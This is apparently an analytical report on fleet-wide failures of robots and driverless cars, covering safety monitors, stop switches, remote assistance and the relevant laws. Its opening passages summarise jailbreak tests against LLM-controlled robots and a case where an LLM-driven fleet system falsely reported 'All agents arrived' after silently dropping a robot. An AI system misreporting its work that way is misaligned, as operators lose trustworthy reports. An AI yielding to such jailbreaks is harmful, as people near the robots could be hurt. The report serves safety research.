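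*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan in two stages. First, a second language model receives general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a map of what the robot has found so far, but not the user's words. It writes specific rules for that place, for example that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. An ordinary program then tests the plan against these rules, step by step, and blocks the plan if it breaks one.

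Researchers tested RoboGuard on 70 harmful requests, including blocking an exit, knocking a shelf onto someone and looking for a place to detonate a bomb, each in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Under an automated jailbreak, the unguarded robot complied with 92.3% of them. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the inner state of both the guard and the map. It let through all the harmless requests. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped every jailbreak attempt, whereas all of them had succeeded without it. That trial included only 35 harmful requests, so the true success rate of jailbreaks against the guarded robot could be as high as 8%.

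The team proves that the program in the second stage reliably enforces its rules. The failures came from the first stage, where the language model sometimes did not write the right rule, for instance when this required recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team stopped that model from reasoning step by step, successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on the map, so if the robot hasn't noticed a person, there is no rule to protect them.

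The remaining 2% to 5% may be a greater risk for a fleet than the figure suggests. Robots with the same guard in similar rooms would probably get rules with the same gaps, so an attacker could reuse a request that works on one robot against the others. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for both planning and checking. Newer models may resist more of the jailbreaks or write better rules, but attackers also have newer models.

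A plan can follow every safety rule and still be wrong. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) had language models direct 20 simulated robots through plans in a fixed format. Software checked each plan's structure and corrected some conflicts. In three of 13 runs, the saved plan sent a robot to collect a load that another robot was already collecting. The format allowed this because each assignment was valid by itself.

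Two other cases are more worrying. In one, an operator asked for a column, one robot behind another, and the system accepted a plan that lined the robots up side by side. In the other, a component reported "All agents arrived" although one robot had not left its starting position. The system had dropped that robot from the task when it replanned, then checked only the others. A hospital that relied on such a report would wrongly believe that every ward had its medicines.

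Tuzov and colleagues recommend that the final report list separately which robots the operator asked for, which the system planned for, which it skipped and which arrived. Such a list would have exposed the missing robot. Their runs can't show how common such errors are or how many their corrections prevent, because the researchers selected the runs and replaced two incomplete ones after changing the software.

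### Monitors that share sensors with what they watch

A monitor can't correct a machine's error if both rely on the same wrong information. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A monitor that relied on the same lidar data as Cruise's collision software might well have allowed the pull-over in 2023, while one that used the car's left-hand camera would have had a better chance of detecting the pedestrian.

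Auto GCAS has the same kind of dependence, because it needs satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its designers therefore made it check its inputs. Other aircraft systems report their failures to it, and it does not take over if a system it relies on has failed. This prevents it from flying a healthy aircraft into the ground, but leaves the pilot without its protection.

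A monitor that uses different sensors and methods from the software it checks is a stronger safeguard, but this independence makes needless stops harder to avoid. Bansal and colleagues' new monitor avoids more of them by using lane information from that software. They prove that this is safe as long as only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection also fails, the monitor gives less protection. Suppose each fault has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of spreading along each link between components. With both detectors faulty, the chance of a failure is 75% with no monitor, 50% with the older monitor and 62.5% with the new one.

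That is probably a good trade for one car, if the two detectors rarely fail together. It is harder to judge for a fleet, because snow could hide lane markings and obstacles from every car in a city on the same morning.

### False alarms across a fleet

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The team therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

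Passengers can't switch off a robotaxi's monitor, but false alarms add up across a fleet. If each monitor stops its car needlessly once every 1,000 hours and correctly once every 100,000 (invented figures), a fleet of 1,000 cars has a needless stop every hour and a justified one about every four days. Staff who release the stopped cars would see 100 false alarms for each real one, and could get used to dismissing alarms without checking them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

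The average also doesn't show the worst case, in which many monitors raise the same false alarm at once. If heavy rain makes one monitor detect obstacles that aren't there, it does the same to every monitor running the same software. One unconfirmed explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is that a safety self-check stopped the cars.

How the cars restart then matters a lot. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that return control as soon as the danger has passed from those that keep it until another condition is met, such as a person's approval. If approval is necessary, a false alarm that stops 1,000 cars creates 1,000 requests to remote staff. Automatic release avoids this queue and might be sensible after a suspected obstacle disappears, but never after an impact, as the Cruise collision showed.

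### A stop switch is also a target

An operator needs a way to stop its whole fleet, for example if a bad software release makes the cars run red lights. But an intruder could use it too. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023) warns of a similar problem with remote updates, which help to close security holes but can become one if the operator doesn't secure them.

The false stop commands in Poland show that this danger is real for trains, but for robotaxis it is inferred from how such a switch works.

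An operator could borrow Uptane's idea and require two people with separate keys to sign a stop command for the whole fleet. It could also limit each command to 50 cars and allow only one command a minute. An intruder would then need 20 minutes to stop 1,000 cars, and somebody might notice in time. The operator could also have cars leave the road before they stop, which would make the command less useful for blocking a city.

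Each of these measures also delays a genuine stop. A car at 15 m/s covers 1.8 kilometres in the two minutes that a second signature might take. That is too long if the car is about to hit someone, so the car's own monitor should handle that case instead of a fleet-wide switch. Grounding a fleet is usually a slower decision. Cruise took more than three weeks to ground its cars after the collision, so another two minutes would have made no difference.

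A car can be designed to stop by itself when it loses contact with the operator, so that an intruder can't keep it running by blocking the stop command. But anyone who can block the signal can then stop the car without needing a key. A faulty train on Singapore's Circle Line accidentally stopped other trains this way. A car that can keep driving safely without contact is less exposed to this attack but harder to stop when the operator has good reason to. No design removes both risks, so the choice depends on which one worries the operator more.

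### People as the last check

People can recognise odd situations that no rule covers, so many designs have the machine ask for help when it is unsure. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns robots that ask too readily can overwhelm the people who answer, and that waiting for an answer slows the robot down. It also says a robot's own uncertainty may not reveal every dangerous situation.

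The work of answering robots' questions is easy to underestimate. If 1,000 hospital robots each ask one question per eight-hour shift and each answer takes two minutes, four or five people can keep up, provided the questions are spread evenly. If an update makes the robots more cautious and each asks every half hour, answering them takes about 67 people. A blackout or a blocked corridor can cause the same jump within minutes.

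This is a good reason to save human approval for decisions that are both rare and hard to reverse, such as moving after a collision or stopping an entire fleet. Automatic checks can handle the rest, but only in situations they were built for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* notes that a robot that can do almost any task may need a monitor with an equally broad understanding of safety. Such a monitor would be about as hard to verify as the robot, which undermines the reason for having a simple one.

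### What it takes to keep going

In the braking example, the simple controller only has to stop the car. In the mathematics, a stationary car counts as permanently safe because it can't run into anything, but a car stopped on an elevated expressway at night isn't safe. A fail-operational car would have a backup that can drive to the next exit, as Zhu Xichan recommended after the Wuhan stoppage.

Aircraft need a backup controller because they can't stop in mid-air. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the older, simpler 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits engineers already understood. Driverless cars have no earlier model with decades of service on which to base a backup.

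A backup that drives the vehicle also has to detect other traffic, change lanes and obey signals. To do this after the main system has failed, it needs working sensors, steering, brakes and power, so the vehicle must carry spares of many of them. Such a backup is also much harder to verify than a controller that only brakes. Bansal and colleagues could prove their monitor safe partly because braking for a stationary obstacle is a simple task.

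The benefit of a backup depends on how independent it is of the main system. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup fails one time in 100 when the car needs it (invented figures). If the failures are independent, a car loses both systems about once in a million hours, or about once every six weeks in a fleet of 1,000 cars that run all day. If one main failure in ten also disables the backup, because both use the same power supply or map, a car somewhere in the fleet loses both about every four days. Money spent on separating the two systems may therefore achieve more than money spent on a better backup.

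A machine that keeps working after a failure may have to do without some of its checks, as a hospital's drug cabinet does in override mode.

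## What the law requires of fleet operators and robot makers

Most laws on robots and driverless vehicles deal with one machine at a time. A few newer ones also affect fleet-wide failures, usually indirectly, and several had not taken effect by December 2026.

| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless vehicle regulations | Robotaxis and, for the first time, heavy trucks | Adopted on 28 April 2026, with the main emergency duties in force since 1 July |
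| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cybersecurity and software updates of new vehicles, in countries that apply them | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, including most service robots | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including mobile robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Connected medical devices | In force since March 2023 |

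China's draft standard would stop driving systems from depending on remote help, but China has not yet adopted it. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving. Even if governments adopted it in June, their first opportunity, it could not take effect much before January 2027 because the treaty requires a six-month wait.

### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put the law into practice through *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which applies to companies that carry the public.

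Since 1 July 2026, these companies have had to certify that they staff a telephone line for emergency services whenever their cars are on public roads. Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Emergency crews standing next to a car must be able to reach them just as fast through a voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs, or let the crew move it.

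The rule makes no exception for a surge in calls, so it indirectly covers a simultaneous failure. A 53-minute hold like the one during San Francisco's blackout would now break it. But a company could comply and still leave the streets blocked. The city's dispatchers made only 31 calls that day. If all 31 had come within one hour and each had taken ten minutes (both figures are invented), about ten people could have answered nearly all of them immediately. The cars' own requests go into a different queue, and the rules set no time limit for answering them.

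Emergency officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A prompt order of this kind might have kept away the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin about eight minutes after the first 911 call.

Such an order suits a shooting or a fire better than a blackout. If San Francisco had ordered every Waymo out of the dark part of the city, the cars would have had to leave through the same intersections without working signals, and those waiting for an answer could not have left. Officials also have to arrange the system beforehand, because a company has 30 business days to give them what they need to use it. In FindLaw's copy of the statute, an emergency must be sudden and unexpected, so a city can't use this power to keep cars away from a fireworks show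 in advance.

Attackers also have a reason to forge an order that moves a whole fleet, as the false stop commands in Poland showed. Companies have only those two minutes to check who sent the order.

### Describing a failure instead of surviving one

The deployment rules do not expressly require evidence that a fleet can cope with a blackout or an earthquake. The DMV had a chance to add such a requirement when it revised its proposal in February 2026, two months after the San Francisco blackout (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

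The rules also require a company to certify that it continuously monitors its driverless cars over a redundant communications network. It must describe what the cars can do if the link fails and how its staff will deal with any that stop as a result. It must also describe how a car whose driving system fails would stop safely, including, as far as practicable, by leaving the active traffic lanes.

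Under such a rule, Baidu would have had to explain in advance what its Wuhan cars would do without the cloud. If Baidu had said they would stop in their lane, a regulator could have objected. But these requirements are written for a single vehicle, and a plan to send someone to a stranded car may be useless when a hundred cars are stranded.

Each applicant must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles are safe. The DMV may also request any further information it considers necessary. It could use that power to ask for a simulated blackout involving every car in the city, but it is not required to.

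Operators must describe how they decide how many remote assistants to have available at a given time, but the California DMV sets no minimum. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA.

A limit on how long cars may wait for an agent when all the traffic lights in a district are out would be more useful than a fixed ratio of agents to cars. One agent for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day but far too few in a blackout, and better software reduces the number of agents a fleet needs. The company could meet a waiting limit with more staff or with cars that send fewer requests for help.

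California also requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet "appropriate and applicable" industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. The rule doesn't specify which standards. It covers hijacks of one car or many, but doesn't require a company to divide its fleet so that an intruder can reach only part of it.

### What California counts as a stopped car

Robotaxi companies must now report vehicle immobilisations to the DMV every quarter, starting with July to September 2026. According to the California State Assembly, an immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the scene or remotely. At most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout on 20 December 2025 could have been reported under this definition, because the car drove on by itself after all the other stops.

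In the form's only question about simultaneous failure, companies must state whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time and blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other. That would catch a cluster like the Cruise cars at Gough and Fulton streets in 2022, but a company might answer no for every one of a hundred cars spread along a ring road. The California DMV could still detect a stoppage like that if it mapped the entries, because each one includes the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres.

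The required entries do not include the cause. To find it out, the DMV can send the company a notice asking what contributed to an incident and what the company has done about it. If the company doesn't answer, it can lose its permit. But the company has to explain the failure only to the DMV, and the rules don't require the DMV to publish the answer, so the public could be left as uninformed as it was in Wuhan.

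Since 1 July 2026 (the Assembly's paper gives the date as 1 January), police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

The DMV's new power to restrict a fleet matters more. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. When Cruise cars repeatedly blocked streets in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut or limit the areas, hours and weather in which the cars operate. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately.

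### The dispute over disclosure

California's other robotaxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, uses a much broader measure called a stoppage event, which includes stops that end when the car drives on by itself. Companies report these events every quarter, but Waymo claims its figures are confidential. It first refused to disclose its total for the blackout, then voluntarily released it, covering 11 hours of stops. Waymo stated that the release did not waive its confidentiality claim for any other data.

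Waymo also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking, because its cars had handled most dark traffic signals and it had already identified improvements. The company opposed further public disclosure of where and under what conditions test services operate, partly because the DMV already publishes a description.

The argument about existing oversight is strongest where two agencies would collect the same information. It is weak on stops, because the DMV's definition excludes nearly all the stops on 20 December. The improvements may well work, but outsiders can't check without later figures to compare.

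Confidentiality is easier to justify for some data than for others. A competitor could use detailed records to learn where a company's cars are busiest, and an attacker who knew how many requests would overwhelm the company's remote staff could try to trigger that many. Neither concern justifies withholding the total number of stops each quarter or their median length, so a regulator could publish those figures and keep the staffing plan confidential.

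Cost is a further objection to any rule that requires spare capacity. Suppose Waymo had to double the roughly 70 agents it had on duty in February 2026, at $40 an hour for each extra agent (an invented figure). That would cost about $25 million a year, or $22 per car per day for 3,000 cars, and the extra agents would have little to do on most days. This is a reason to let companies reduce requests instead of adding agents, but it does not justify leaving their capacity untested.

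Recalls are the main exception to the secrecy. Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to file a report, which NHTSA publishes. The public learned about Waymo's school bus defect and Cruise's collision software from these reports. California now requires the manufacturer to send it a copy on the same day. However, a shortage of remote staff is not obviously a vehicle defect, so manufacturers may not have to report it.

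Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. The government aims to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The inspectors would be well placed to explain a stoppage like Wuhan's, because a company may be more candid when the investigation can't end in a fine.

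### A federal letter and the cities' case

In early July 2026, NHTSA wrote to driverless vehicle developers. Some cars had been driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones, and obstructing ambulances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. The agency urged the companies to find solutions and said it would arrange meetings. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes the meetings as mandatory and due by the end of July, but the Los Angeles Times does not.

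The letter created no new legal standard, but it puts pressure on the companies because NHTSA can open an investigation or seek a recall if the problem continues. It addressed how cars behave at emergency scenes, so a company could satisfy it and still have no plan for a blackout.

Cities deal with many of the problems that state and federal rules leave unsolved. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially citywide. It cited stalled cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours, and argued that the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total because many happened late at night.

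California requires a company to notify local authorities before it starts, including where and when its cars will run, but the company doesn't need their consent. A city can order cars away from an emergency, but only the state can limit the fleet. Texas goes further and bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin can't enforce its expectations about geofences through local law.

The cities' best argument is that they pay for problems they can't control. In Austin, emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital. Bryant Walker Smith told the Los Angeles Times that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility. When firefighters move stalled cars, cities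 are also subsidizing the companies and reducing their incentive to prevent stalls.

Different rules in every city, though, would make it harder to establish a single procedure for every company. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants one because a crew with a four-minute response time can't look up how to immobilise each model. A sensible division would be for the state to set the procedures and technical standards and for cities to cap the number of cars near a hospital or at a large event. California's DMV already has the power to impose such a cap, so the state could let cities request one and require the DMV to answer promptly.

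### Cars under the UN rules

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and to report its monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have had to comply. An annex lists threats the maker must consider, including an attack that stops a central server from providing services vehicles rely on. The regulation therefore covers a server outage that stops many cars at once if an attacker causes it, but not if the server crashes by itself.

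Regulation 156 requires the maker to protect software updates against tampering. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the old software or enter a safe state. The regulation doesn't require a trial on a few vehicles first, so an update that installs correctly but contains a driving error could go to every car on the same day.

The United States applies neither regulation, so neither binds Waymo there. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity.

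### Robots under European law

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply to delivery robots and robot cleaners placed on the market from 20 January 2027. Robots placed on the market earlier can stay in service under the previous directive. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. Connecting another device to a robot must not create a hazard either. The server for Aethon's TUG hospital robots, which accepted connections without a login, would have had trouble meeting that standard if a hijacked robot could hurt someone.

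The regulation also requires that an interruption of the power supply or communication network not lead to a hazardous situation, and that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to stop it remotely. Both requirements concern the machine itself, so 30 hospital carts that stop gently at the same moment may satisfy them, even though the hospital would then have no deliveries.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to regulating fleets, because it covers the maker's servers when a product needs them to work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attack is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also applies to products already on the market. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the reports don't automatically become public.

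A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated does not trigger the 24-hour duty. Unitree's Bluetooth flaw would therefore have required an early warning only if an attacker had used it. The act also covers severe incidents that affect a product's security. A crash with no attacker might qualify if it disabled important functions, depending on how regulators interpret the wording.

The broader duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, fix new flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They will also need a contact address for reports of flaws and a policy for handling them. Pudu had no such address when a researcher tried to warn it in 2025, and the exoskeleton maker Hypershell turned researchers away. After that date, neither company could lawfully lack a contact address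 or turn away such reports for new products for the European market.

The act exempts cars and medical devices already covered by their own EU rules. A robot that carries medicines could therefore fall under a different cybersecurity law from an infusion pump.

### Which hospital machines count as medical devices

The United States has similar requirements. Under section 524B, the maker of a connected medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. It must also provide updates, and must do so as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

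A medical device is, roughly, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A cart that carries meals, linen and medicines probably doesn't qualify, because it only transports things. If so, the law would not have applied to the TUG, even though an intruder could have delayed a patient's drugs.

The law is less clear-cut for automated dispensing cabinets. In November 2024 the FDA sent BD, which makes the Pyxis cabinets, a warning letter about quality problems, so the agency treats at least some cabinets as medical devices. But the cybersecurity requirements in section 524B apply only when a maker has to submit a device for review before selling it. Many low-risk devices are exempt from review, so a cabinet can be a medical device without having to meet those requirements.

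Even where the law applies, it concerns flaws that outsiders could exploit. It doesn't require the maker to show that a hospital could still get drugs out if every cabinet lost its network connection, or to limit how many cabinets one bad update could disable.

To receive Medicare payments, American hospitals must have an emergency plan that covers all hazards and test it twice a year. Federal health privacy rules also require a plan for protecting patient data while systems are down. A hospital can meet the testing requirement with a flood exercise and a mass casualty exercise, without ever practising how to work when its drug cabinets are down.
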